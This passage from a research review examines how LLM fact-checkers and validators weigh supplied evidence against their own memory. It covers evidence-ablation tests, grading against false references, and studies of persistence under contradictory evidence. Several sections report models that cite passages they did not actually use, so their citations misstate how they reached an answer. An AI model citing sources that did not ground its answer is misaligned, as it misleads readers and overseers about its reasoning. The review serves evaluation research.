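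A closed-book prompt can also understate a model's knowledge. Vazhentsev and colleagues trained a small classifier, INTRA, to judge claims from Llama's internal activations. It averaged 77.7 without evidence, the same as Llama with search results. But INTRA was trained on claims similar to those in one of the nine datasets. With that dataset excluded, INTRA averaged 76.2, compared with 74.9 for Llama with a closed-book prompt and 78.3 for Llama with search.

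A validator can sometimes label claims correctly without evidence or knowledge of the facts, because the wording of a claim can give away its label. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, use claim-only tests to detect datasets with this problem. On ClimateCheck, a set of social-media claims, the most accurate system (61.8%) was a fairly small model trained on the claims alone, which beat LLMs that had retrieved evidence. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), a trained classifier that saw only biomedical claims reached a macro-F1 (an accuracy measure that gives each label equal weight) of 0.547, against 0.331 for an LLM. The classifier is unlikely to know more medicine than the LLM and probably learned which phrasings go with which label. A closed-book baseline therefore measures everything a validator can do without evidence,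 not only what it remembers.

Models that are allowed to abstain may still answer. *Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers* (2026) tested two models on 100 scientific claims from the SciFact dataset and let them answer "not enough information". Without evidence, the models gave this answer for 4% and 9% of all claims, and for only 6% and 17% of the claims where it was correct. With the right papers, they gave it for 78% and 86% of the claims where it was correct.

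### What the gap between the two scores measures

The difference between the closed-book score and the score with evidence can be the same whether a validator relied on the evidence for a few verdicts or for all of them. Suppose it judges 70 of 100 claims correctly without evidence and 80 with it. This 10-point gap could arise in at least three ways. The validator may have kept its 70 correct verdicts from memory and used the evidence to get ten more right. The evidence may have corrected 25 verdicts and spoiled 15. Or the validator may have ignored its memory and read the evidence for every claim, reaching the same verdict as before on most of them.

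The gap is the number of claims judged correctly only with the evidence, minus the number judged correctly only without it. Here at least ten correct verdicts depended on the evidence, but the gap sets no upper limit on that number. When memory and evidence support the same verdict, comparing the scores cannot show which one the validator used.

The same small gain from evidence can have different causes. In the experiment by Bernardelle and colleagues, evidence added one point for Llama-3.1-70B on Climate-FEVER and one point for Qwen3-32B on HOVER. Llama was already at 83%, so it may have known most of the answers. Qwen3-32B went from 64% to 65%, so it still misjudged about a third of the claims with all the necessary facts in the prompt. Trouble combining the evidence better explains its small gain.

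The gap also depends on the quality of the evidence, and can be negative. Usmanova and colleagues found that adding retrieved evidence lowered the accuracy of LLMs on ClimateCheck, and that replacing it with gold evidence raised accuracy by 14–22 points across models. *CaseFacts* (2026) found that web search lowered a model's accuracy on claims about US Supreme Court cases from 60.0% to 57.4%. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, the LLM's score rose only from 0.331 to 0.343 with retrieved papers, but reached 0.648 with gold evidence.

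A negative gap may partly reflect careful checking. If the retrieved pages don't settle a claim, a validator that follows them should answer "not enough information". The benchmark counts this as an error when its label is "supports" or "refutes", but gives credit to a validator that ignores the pages and answers correctly from memory. Sometimes, though, the evidence is present and the model fails to use it. Bernardelle and colleagues placed gold evidence four fifths of the way through prompts padded with unrelated text. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on Climate-FEVER was then 33–44%, depending on prompt length, compared with 75% when it was given only the claim.

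At the other extreme, *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested models on facts about which their information might be outdated, such as a person who has since died. Search raised accuracy on claim checks by 27.0 points for Qwen3-8B and 42.1 for GPT-OSS-120B. A single figure for how much a validator relies on evidence therefore means little unless readers know which claims and evidence were used to measure it.

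### Removing the sentences that the validator cites

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, test individual verdicts more directly. Their method, Fact-Ablated Evaluation (FAE), works as follows:

1. The validator receives a claim and a numbered list of sentences. It gives a verdict and cites the sentences that justify it.
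2. The experimenters delete the cited sentences and ask for a new verdict on the same claim.
3. They delete whatever the validator cites this time and ask again, for four rounds of deletion in all.

The experimenters used only claims labelled "supports" or "refutes" based on the full text. Without the evidence, a validator that relies on it should answer "not enough information". The scoring still counts the original label as correct, so the ideal validator's accuracy falls to zero. In one example, the claim was that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. When the experimenters deleted the supporting sentence, a Llama model kept its verdict and cited an unrelated sentence instead.

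Three metrics summarise the fall. Let *a*₀ be the accuracy before any deletion and *a*₁ to *a*₄ the accuracies after each round.

- Immediate sensitivity is 1 − *a*₁/*a*₀, the share of the original accuracy lost after one deletion.
- End-state retention is 1 − *a*₄/*a*₀, the share lost by the end. Despite its name, a high value means that the validator retained little.
- Ideal offset is 1 minus the average of *a*₁ to *a*₄, so it takes every round into account.

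All three measures are 100% for the ideal validator. Suppose accuracy starts at 80% and then goes to 40%, 24%, 16% and 16%. Immediate sensitivity is 1 − 40/80 = 50%, and end-state retention is 1 − 16/80 = 80%. The last four accuracies average 24%, so ideal offset is 76%.

Ideal offset uses raw accuracies, so it inflates the scores of weak validators. A validator that starts at 40% accuracy and stays there throughout the deletions still gets an ideal offset of 60%, while its other two scores are zero.

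Deng and colleagues tested four models on FEVER (claims checked against Wikipedia), SciFact, Climate-FEVER and Check-COVID. Each cell gives immediate sensitivity, end-state retention and ideal offset, in percent:

| Validator | FEVER | SciFact | Climate-FEVER | Check-COVID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 55 / 78 / 71 | 63 / 99 / 87 | 75 / 97 / 93 | 66 / 97 / 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 75 / 98 / 91 | 76 / 98 / 92 | 74 / 97 / 94 | 71 / 96 / 89 |
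| Qwen2.5-32B | 67 / 95 / 85 | 74 / 100 / 92 | 80 / 100 / 96 | 69 / 100 / 89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44 / 68 / 63 | 48 / 93 / 76 | 37 / 73 / 71 | 45 / 93 / 74 |

The results are easier to interpret as accuracies. These are the percentages before any deletion, after the first round and after the fourth, calculated from the published metrics:

| Validator | FEVER | SciFact | Climate-FEVER | Check-COVID |
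|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87 → 39 → 19 | 83 → 31 → 1 | 65 → 16 → 2 | 89 → 30 → 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81 → 20 → 1 | 77 → 18 → 2 | 49 → 13 → 2 | 80 → 23 → 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83 → 27 → 4 | 76 → 20 → 0 | 52 → 10 → 0 | 84 → 26 → 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83 → 47 → 27 | 83 → 43 → 6 | 69 → 44 → 19 | 83 → 46 → 6 |

Deng and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf LLMs rely more on parametric knowledge than on the evidence they receive, but the table supports a weaker conclusion. Three of the four models lost more than half of their accuracy on every dataset after a single deletion. By the fourth round, every model except Llama was close to zero on every dataset, apart from GPT-4o-mini on FEVER. Accuracy after the first deletion was still between a fifth and three fifths of its original level, and that remainder needs explaining.

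### Whether memory explains the surviving verdicts

A verdict may stay the same after the cited sentence is deleted because the validator cited the wrong sentence. If it relied on sentence 1 but cited sentence 7, deleting sentence 7 leaves the real evidence in place. Models do cite irrelevant sources. In *Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers*, the closed-book models cited real papers for 97 and 80 of the 100 claims, but a second model judged only 1 of 186 and 2 of 141 citations relevant. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) examined cases where models cite passages they did not use. Training search agents to give correct answers had no detectable effect on how often this happened, so a more accurate validator is not necessarily more likely to cite the evidence it used.

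Deng and colleagues accept that low immediate sensitivity can result from a wrong citation. Their main safeguard is to repeat the deletion, so that a sentence the validator missed in one round can be cited and deleted in a later one. Wholly wrong citations can also account for only part of the low sensitivity. On FEVER, GPT-4o-mini gave the right verdict on 87% of claims, and on 82% it also cited at least one gold sentence. This leaves about 5% of claims that it got right without citing any gold sentence, far fewer than the 39% it still judged correctly after the first deletion.

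Incomplete citation is a more serious problem. GPT-4o-mini cited only 70% of the gold sentences on FEVER, and Llama 69%. The rest stayed in the text, where any one of them might settle the claim. Documents can also contain valid evidence that the dataset's annotators never marked. Deng and colleagues list this among the limitations of FAE and say they cannot guarantee the removal of all supporting evidence.

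The later rounds help distinguish leftover evidence from memory. Deleting sentences doesn't change a model's memory, so a verdict that rests on memory alone should stay the same in every round. On SciFact, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 31% after one deletion and 1% after four. Leftover evidence easily explains this drop, since each round removes more of it. Memory could also explain it if the model relies on memory only while some text is left to cite.

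The strongest sign of memory is on FEVER, where GPT-4o-mini and Llama still had 19% and 27% accuracy after four rounds. FEVER's claims come from Wikipedia, which is a standard part of LLM training data. But models sometimes cite nothing, or a sentence number that doesn't exist, and then nothing is deleted in that round. Any evidence still in the text stays there and could explain some of the remaining accuracy.

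Deng and colleagues looked for further signs of memory inside Llama. They compared its internal state just before each verdict with its state when given only the claim and an instruction to use general knowledge. As they removed evidence sentences, Llama's state moved towards this closed-book state on three of the four datasets. On SciFact the movement was small, with the similarity measure rising from 0.427 to 0.456. Some movement would occur even if Llama used no memory, because removing evidence makes a prompt more like one that never had any. They also ruled out random switching as a cause of the falls in accuracy, since models changed directly between "supports" and "refutes" in less than 3% of cases.

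Human annotators can judge whether the remaining text still contains enough evidence. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022), in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, removed parts of the evidence and asked annotators whether the missing part mattered. When it did, the models they tested often failed to detect the omission, catching 63% of cases when a date was missing but only 21% when an adverbial phrase was. These were older models trained for fact-checking, but the same human check would make FAE's results much easier to interpret.

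Another solution is to test the model's memory of each removed item. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) asked models questions about research, with a list of papers in the prompt. It replaced the most relevant paper and also tested whether the model remembered that paper when no papers were supplied. The replacement reduced the share of answers that hedged by 47 percentage points when the model did not remember the paper, but by only 14 when it did. This is clearer evidence of memory than a verdict that stays the same after evidence is removed, because the remaining text alone would not produce such a difference. More capable models also remembered more of the papers, so removing evidence is likely to have less effect on a stronger validator, and the four models that Deng and colleagues tested are well behind the best of 2026.

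### Training a validator to abstain

Deng and colleagues also developed a training method, REAL (Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning), to stop validators from giving verdicts when the evidence is missing. Each training claim appears twice. The model learns to give the correct verdict and cite the gold sentences when it has the full text, and to answer "not enough information" and cite nothing when those sentences are deleted.

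Unmarked evidence would spoil the second kind of example by teaching the model to abstain when it should answer. To reduce this problem, the experimenters had three other LLMs search each text for supporting sentences and added those that a majority found. This improves the training data but does not remove leftover evidence from the FAE tests.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B on FEVER alone and tested it on all four datasets. To separate the effect of the deleted-evidence examples, they also trained a version without them. The table gives accuracy with the full text, followed by immediate sensitivity, in percent:

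| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | FEVER | SciFact | Climate-FEVER | Check-COVID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.1 / 43.8 | 82.7 / 47.7 | 69.4 / 37.1 | 83.1 / 44.7 |
| Trained without deleted-evidence examples | 96.1 / 10.8 | 91.1 / 14.4 | 84.8 / 7.7 | 91.1 / 13.1 |
| REAL | 95.7 / 99.1 | 89.4 / 92.2 | 74.9 / 95.6 | 88.9 / 92.6 |

REAL is more accurate than the original model on every dataset, and Deng and colleagues say that better use of evidence does not reduce accuracy. But REAL is less accurate than the version without deleted-evidence examples, by 0.4 points on FEVER, 1.7 on SciFact, 2.2 on Check-COVID and 9.9 on Climate-FEVER. Ordinary fine-tuning, which lacks both those examples and the added evidence sentences, scored 84.5% on Climate-FEVER.

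Some of this loss may come from REAL removing leakage. If the supplied sentences did not settle a climate claim and the other version answered it from memory, REAL would lose a point by correctly abstaining. It would also lose a point by abstaining when the evidence was sufficient, and the accuracy figures cannot separate these cases.

The middle row also needs caution. The experimenters had excluded claims labeled "not enough information", so this version was trained without any examples of abstaining. It still scored about 86% on FEVER and 78% on Climate-FEVER after four rounds of deletion. Memory, clues in the wording and leftover evidence could all contribute to these scores, but part of the contrast with REAL arises because this version had learned always to choose a side, while REAL had learned to abstain.

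More generally, FAE measures only what a validator does when evidence is missing, which may differ from how it reaches a verdict when evidence is present. A model could judge every claim from memory and use the evidence only to decide whether to answer. It would get perfect FAE scores, and only evidence altered to contradict its memory would reveal this.

REAL also removes evidence in much the same way in training and testing, by deleting sentences from a document. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) found in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* that a model trained to recognise one kind of missing evidence often fails to recognise others. They trained a small validator to answer "not enough information" when a placeholder replaced the evidence. It did this perfectly, but recognised none of 54 cases in which the text was related to the claim but insufficient. Training with unrelated passages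 raised this to 22%, and training with closely related but insufficient passages raised it to 69%. REAL's examples are closer to this last kind, but that doesn't establish whether REAL would also abstain when a search returns a plausible page that lacks the decisive fact, which often happens in practice.

### From claims to drafts

Checking a reasoner's draft differs from fact-checking a claim in two ways that affect how far these results apply. A fact-checker only has to refute "Sydney is the capital of Australia", whereas a validator that rewrites drafts must also supply "Canberra". The closed-book baseline for such a validator is its accuracy in answering the question, which may be much lower than its accuracy in judging a claim. Many validators also have to accept or reject each draft, so when the evidence is insufficient they must decide on some other basis, as the models that could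 not abstain did.

Vazhentsev and colleagues made some of their test claims from Llama-3.1-8B's answers to questions in PopQA, a set that includes many obscure facts, so these claims are close to real drafts. When Llama judged them itself, its ROC-AUC was 72.8 both with and without search results. GPT-4.1 scored 84.7 on the same claims without search results, which is higher than any of the three small models scored with search results. A developer who replaced Llama with GPT-4.1 as the validator and added search at the same time could easily credit search with a gain of about 12 points that came from changing the model.

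## Experiments that contradict what the validator knows

To find out whether a validator relies on the evidence it is given or on its own memory, an experimenter can alter the evidence so that the two conflict. Suppose the answer being checked says Australia's capital is Sydney, and the passage has been altered to name Perth instead of Canberra. A validator that follows the passage will change the answer to "Perth", and one that relies on memory will change it to "Canberra". With the true passage, both would answer "Canberra", so the experimenter couldn't tell them apart. Deleting the passage would show only what a validator does without evidence.

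The test works only if the validator holds the belief that the evidence contradicts and the edit leaves no trace of the original answer, both of which are harder to ensure than they seem.

### Grading against a false reference answer

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested judges that grade an answer against a reference answer, which is close to the job of a validator that can only accept or reject drafts. They took questions from four datasets, added a false reference to each question's original one, and wrote an answer to match each reference. A judge should accept any answer that matches the reference the judge was given, even if that reference is false.

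The experimenters made false references in two main ways. In a random swap, they replaced the correct answer with another of the same type from the same dataset, so the main enemy of Mowgli in *The Jungle Book* became Bing Russell instead of Shere Khan. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable mistake, such as that Iceland is made up of "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes". They kept only false references that contradicted what the judges believed.

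In the random-swap tests, every judge was at least 92% accurate with the original references. The table shows how many points of accuracy each one lost with the false references on two of the datasets, NQ-Open (general knowledge) and SciQ (school science):

| Judge | NQ-Open, random | SciQ, random | NQ-Open, plausible | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 48.7 | 13.0 | 22.0 |
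| GPT-4.1 | 27.2 | 41.1 | 11.0 | 16.4 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8 | 48.0 | 4.1 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 27.6 | 41.1 | 3.5 | 11.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 33.4 | 59.8 | 3.5 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7 | 42.3 | 1.2 | 15.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30.4 | 49.3 | 3.2 | 16.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 24.2 | 57.6 | 5.3 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.7 | 44.3 | 3.4 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 14.6 | 40.0 | 1.9 | 10.4 |
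| Qwen3-30B | 28.9 | 49.3 | 5.8 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 7.2 | 13.8 | 2.1 | 3.5 |

Lee and colleagues describe this as a fundamental limitation of LLM judges, but GPT-5 is nearly an exception, losing at most 2.8 points on any dataset with either kind of swap. Extended reasoning may partly explain this, since GPT-5 reasons before it answers and the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B lost far less than the ordinary version. Reasoning helped the smaller Qwen3-4B much less.

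The losses from plausible swaps probably matter more in practice. When a reference contradicts what the validator learned because the facts have since changed, it will usually look like a plausible mistake and seldom like an absurd one.

### Judges that reject both answers

The accuracy figures hide large differences in how the judges fail. A judge that graded purely from memory would accept the remembered answer and reject the swapped one, so it would score close to 0% with false references. GPT-4o scored 49.8% on SciQ with random swaps. Splitting the scores by answer shows why:

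| Judge (SciQ, random swaps) | Correctly rejected the remembered answer | Correctly accepted the swapped answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5 | 91.8% | 98.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.1% | 30.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23.1% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 24.0% | 92.7% |

GPT-4o rejected most answers that matched only the reference and most that matched only its own memory, as if an answer had to match both. Qwen3-4B with reasoning usually accepted an answer that matched either one. Of these five judges, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B came closest to grading from memory despite the reference.

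Given these patterns, a validator like GPT-4o would seldom approve a remembered answer that the evidence contradicts, but it would reject many drafts that correctly report a recent change. A validator like Qwen3-4B would approve those drafts along with many outdated ones. Neither fault would show up on a benchmark whose reference answers agree with the validator's memory.

### What makes a judge disregard the reference

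To confirm that memory was responsible, Lee and colleagues took questions where a judge's own answer differed from the original reference and used that answer as the new reference. The accuracy gap between original and swapped references almost disappeared. They conclude that the judges can follow the grading instructions and fail only when the reference contradicts their own answers.

The result also limits that conclusion. On these questions, the original reference was the one that contradicted the judge's own answer, yet the judge graded about equally well with either reference. Disagreement alone therefore doesn't make a judge disregard a reference. A likely explanation is that the judges were unsure of these answers, or recognised the right one when they saw it, so their own answers had little effect on their grading.

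Two other comparisons suggest that the strength of the belief matters. Swapping in a famous person caused larger losses than swapping in an obscure one. A judge model can have learned enough about Dwayne Johnson to rule him out as the Elephant Man, but it may have learned nothing about Jeong Ji-u. On FreshQA, which sorts questions by how often their answers change, judges disregarded references most on facts that never change and least on facts that change quickly. Greater knowledge can therefore make a validator less likely to follow the reference it is given, especially on the well-known facts that are common in many benchmarks.

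Lee and colleagues also tried four changes to the prompt, all with GPT-4o. Telling it to grade only by the reference and ignore its own knowledge cut the random-swap losses by 9 to 15 points but left losses of 18.5 to 34.1 points. Worked examples of swapped references made little difference overall. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step reduced the losses from plausible swaps on all four datasets, to as little as 2.1 points, but raised the random-swap loss on SciQ from 48.7 to 66.2 points. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which step-by-step reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all 50 GPT-4o had relied on its own knowledge. Taking a majority vote over several such answers did not solve the problem.

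### Correcting mistakes and resisting false evidence

A validator that sticks to its memory may be right to do so. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, built a test that accounts for this, called PAVE (Prior-Aware Verifier Evaluation). PAVE first asks the validator ten times, without evidence, whether a claim is true. The validator counts as confident if all ten verdicts agree, and as uncertain otherwise. PAVE also separates right verdicts from wrong ones, which gives four states of prior knowledge.

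The validator then receives evidence that contradicts its verdict. If the verdict was wrong, the evidence is true, and the correction rate is the share of wrong verdicts that the validator corrects. If the verdict was right, the evidence is false, and the persistence rate is the share of right verdicts that it keeps. GPT-4o made the false evidence by replacing key names in the true evidence or changing its meaning. The claims came from three fact-checking collections.

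The margin combines the two rates:

margin = correction rate + persistence rate − 1

For example, DeepSeek-v3 corrected 40.75% of its confident errors and kept 71.7% of its confident right verdicts, which gives a margin of 0.4075 + 0.717 − 1 = +0.125. Its margin for uncertain verdicts was +0.110. The overall margins that Sun and colleagues publish are the sum of the two, so they can range from −2 to +2. The next table gives the rates for confident verdicts and the published margin. The last column averages how often the validator followed false evidence and how often it followed true evidence, again for confident verdicts:

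| Validator | Persistence rate | Correction rate | Published margin | Followed the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 71.7% | 40.8% | +0.235 | 34.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.3% | 43.7% | +0.085 | 43.7% |
| Phi-4 | 49.4% | 42.8% | −0.004 | 46.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.6% | 29.8% | −0.115 | 39.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 71.6% | 26.4% | −0.190 | 27.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 24.7% | −0.521 | 42.3% |
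| Llama3-8B | 30.0% | 30.8% | −0.661 | 50.4% |

A validator that always ignores the evidence has a margin of zero, because it keeps every right verdict but corrects no wrong ones. The margin is also zero for a validator that always follows the evidence, because it corrects every wrong verdict but keeps no right ones. To get a positive margin, a validator has to tell true evidence from false, which it can do only by using other things it knows or by noticing something odd in the altered text.

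Five of the seven validators had negative margins. Llama3-8B abandoned 70% of its confident correct verdicts when given false evidence, but only 31% of its confident wrong ones when given true evidence. Sun and colleagues call the model "stubborn", which fits the 31% but not the 70%. The two kinds of evidence may also have differed in strength, since GPT-4o wrote the false evidence to contradict the original, while the true evidence came from real fact-checks and may have settled the claims less directly.

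Accuracy without evidence was a poor guide to these results. Qwen3-32B gave the right verdict on 87.7% of claims from memory and DeepSeek-v3 on 64.2%. After false evidence, both were right on about 45% of all claims. (Qwen3-32B's rates also varied a great deal, with standard deviations above 20 points, so its place in the table is uncertain.)

### Success in one test and leakage in another

PAVE and the swapped-reference test score the same behaviour in opposite ways. If a validator reads the altered passage about Perth and still answers "Canberra", PAVE counts this as persistence, which is good, but an evidence-only check counts it as leakage.

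The choice between these standards can reverse a ranking. Llama3-8B has the worst margin of the seven validators but followed the evidence most often, while DeepSeek-v3 has the best margin but ranks sixth for following the evidence. Even the last column is only a rough measure, since a validator may fail to follow true evidence because it misunderstood the text.

The two papers conflict partly because their instructions differed. Sun and colleagues told their validators to use the evidence together with their own knowledge, so resisting a false passage was part of the task. Lee and colleagues gave their judges a reference answer that defined what counted as correct.

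Whether a validator should follow the evidence it is given or override it with its own knowledge depends on the use. Readers of a news site want its fact-checker to detect when a search has returned a fabricated page. A company that checks drafts against its new refund policy wants a validator that applies that policy, even if the model learned the old one in training. When a validator uses its own knowledge to reject false evidence, the whole system becomes more accurate, but this weakens the case that the measured gain came from the evidence.

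Sun and colleagues also propose a method that deliberately uses the model's memory. It queries the model several times with the evidence and several times without it, and gives the answer from memory if that answer is clearly more stable. On Mistral-7B, this raised average accuracy across true and false evidence to 57.1%, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative. A developer could reasonably adopt the method for its accuracy, but could not then attribute every correction to retrieval.

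### Events after the training cutoff

PAVE also includes claims about events that happened after the validators' training data ended. Sun and colleagues collected 3,995 true claims from Wikipedia's record of current events in 2024 and 2025, with the news reports that Wikipedia cites as evidence. They kept only claims that the validator had called false without evidence. With the reports, the validators accepted very different shares of the claims:

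| Validator | Claims accepted after reading the evidence |
|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 36.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.4% |
| Phi-4 | 24.6% |

Sun and colleagues suggest that models take in new facts more readily than they revise mistaken beliefs. The results for Llama3-8B fit this suggestion, as it changed 95% of its confident wrong verdicts about new events but 31% of those about older claims. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Phi-4 showed the opposite pattern.

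Every claim here was true, so a validator that answered "supports" whenever it saw a related news report would score 100%. A high score therefore doesn't prove careful reading. Adding false claims about recent events, with evidence that refuted them, would show whether Llama3-8B checked the claims against the reports or just answered "supports" regardless of what they said.

A wrong verdict about a new event does not necessarily come from memory. A model trained before 2025 cannot remember that something in 2025 did not happen. It may call a claim false because it doesn't recognise the event, so the test partly measures how easily evidence overcomes the model's caution about unfamiliar events. Models can also get new claims right by extrapolating. GPT-4o-mini, whose training data ended in October 2023, accepted a claim that Everton would play their last match at Goodison Park in May 2025,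 because it knew about the club's plans to move.

### Whether larger models rely more on memory

Sun and colleagues found that larger models did better. Within the Llama 3 family, the margin rose with size, reaching +0.50 at 70 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues, however, found that size did not reliably help and sometimes hurt. With random swaps on NQ-Open, Qwen2.5-32B lost more accuracy than Qwen2.5-7B, although Llama-3.1-70B lost slightly less than Llama-3.1-8B.

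Much of this disagreement arises because the tests score the same behavior differently. A model that knows more facts and sticks to them scores higher on persistence in PAVE and loses accuracy when it grades against false references. But the largest Llama model also accepted true corrections more often, which stronger memory alone would not explain, so it may have been better at reading the evidence too.

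*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It tested 31 open models with prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. Larger models gave the remembered answer more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and reliance on memory across six types of fact. This is partly because the smallest models could not name the author of any book in the test even without a contradiction, so they had no remembered answer to give.

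Other factors could matter more than model size. On average, the training that turns a base model into an assistant reduced reliance on memory by 12.7 points in Qwen3 models and raised it by 20.9 points in Ministral's standard assistants. Rewording the question changed this reliance by as much as 95 points in Qwen3-14B. A developer therefore can't infer from a model's size how it will use evidence, and a result from one prompt may not hold for another.

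### How the task changes the result

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026), in *Task Matters*, gave models different tasks using the same facts. They first identified the answer a model believed, then wrote passages that agreed with it, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. If a model believed that ejected boulders had carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradiction might attribute the grooves to Mars's gravity, and an absurd one to an alien dance party.

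Contradiction had little effect when the model only had to copy the relevant sentence, but it hurt performance much more when the model had to answer a question using only the passage. GPT-5.2, the most advanced model in the study, had the largest gap. Its accuracy was about 31 points lower for absurd passages than for passages that agreed with what it knew. Sun, Bai and Dredze report that every model did worse with contradictory passages on this task, but in their detailed scores Mistral-7B did better with plausible contradictions (57.5%) than with agreeing passages (44.8%).

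False references had barely affected GPT-5's grading in the earlier test. The two results are compatible because a grader mainly compares two short answers, whereas GPT-5.2 had to work out an answer from a strange passage. A validator may therefore follow the evidence it is given when comparing a draft with a reference answer, but rely more on memory when interpreting a document.

The reverse failure was even larger. When GPT-5.2 was told to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an absurd one. To measure a closed-book baseline, an experimenter therefore has to remove the evidence from the prompt, because telling the validator to disregard it will not give a clean measure of what the validator knows.

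Repeating a contradictory passage several times also made models rely on it more, often as much as adding an explanation of why it was right. Repetition adds no evidence, so how much a validator relies on a text depends partly on how prominent the text is. Changing the length or layout of the evidence may therefore change the result.

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, found that false input had very little effect on another simple task. Nine open models turned short database entries about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences, and some of the entries were false. A judge model rated the sentences for faithfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, and those based on false entries scored only 0.05 points lower. The models did occasionally write what they remembered instead of what the entry said. When one entry dated the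 Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote the true year, 1620.

The size of the effect depended on the judge. Kochelka and colleagues used Kimi K3 because it agreed fairly well with human ratings, but the loss was 0.18 points when DeepSeek V4 Pro judged the same sentences. Relative to human ratings, Kimi K3 also scored sentences based on true entries more generously than those based on false ones. Using an LLM judge to measure knowledge leakage can therefore introduce more leakage.

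Sun, Bai and Dredze saw the same problem in a small check of GPT-4o as a judge. One passage recommended treating toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil. A model repeated this advice, as instructed, and GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. Across 50 answers, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less (kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement) than the graders agreed with each other (0.90).

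### Citations for answers that came from memory

A validator may cite a passage for a correction that it made from memory. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested for this problem in models that write answers from retrieved passages. They took a date or other number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, changed it throughout the passages and asked the question again. If the model repeated the original number, it had answered from memory.

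The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, answered from memory in 1.2% of the usable cases, compared with 13.3% for Qwen2.5-14B and 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. The models cited sources for these answers about as often as for their other answers. Qwen2.5-7B cited sources for all 35 of its answers from memory, and Qwen2.5-14B did so for 50 of its 56.

The first version of this experiment made the problem look about twice as large as it was. The researchers had changed the text of each passage but not its title, so a model could still read the original year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". They found the mistake when human readers disagreed with the automatic labels. Any experiment that alters evidence can go wrong in this way.

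Developers often verify citations with an entailment checker, a model that judges whether one text follows from another. Abbas and colleagues tested whether such a checker gave lower scores to answers from memory. For Qwen2.5-7B, the checker's ROC-AUC on the cited passages was 0.532, and the uncertainty range included 0.5, the score for guessing. Three other entailment models did no better when the researchers compared answers with the retrieved passages.

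The explanation given by Abbas and colleagues cannot account for this result. They argue that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer, so the check succeeds, but here the edit had removed the original number from every passage. None of the 35 cited passages contained the number in the answer, whereas the cited passage contained it for 96.5% of the other cited answers. Searching for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, so the checker was missing contradictions in the text it was given.

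Their explanation does apply to ordinary, unedited passages, where a better checker would not help. If a validator changes "Sydney" to "Canberra" from memory and then cites the encyclopaedia passage, the passage supports the correction, so even a perfect checker would approve it. The citation still helps a reader confirm the answer, but it does not show that the passage caused the correction.

The models in this study wrote answers rather than checking drafts, and the largest had 14 billion parameters. The rates may differ for a large validator checking a draft, but the limit on entailment checks follows from logic, so it holds for any model.

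### When evidence and memory agree

In ordinary use, the evidence usually agrees with what a well-informed validator remembers, and the validator may behave differently when they conflict. In 25.7% of records, Qwen2.5-14B reported the altered number but also gave the true one and objected that the source seemed wrong. Both the evidence and the model's memory affected these answers, so a test that attributes each answer to only one of them can't classify them well.

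The size of the contradiction matters too. When Abbas and colleagues moved a date by 2 to 5 years, Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory in 4.6% of cases. The rate rose to 8.2% for shifts of 18 to 40 years and 16.3% for shifts of 120 to 200 years. The losses from random and plausible swaps follow the same pattern. When there is no contradiction, both sources give the same answer, so the method can't measure how often the model relies on memory. The rate may be even lower in that case, or it may be higher because nothing in the passage surprises the model. Sun, Bai and Dredze mention earlier work by Kortukov and colleagues in which models updated their answers more reliably with realistic documents than with synthetic ones, which is another reason not to treat rates from artificial conflicts as estimates of everyday behaviour.

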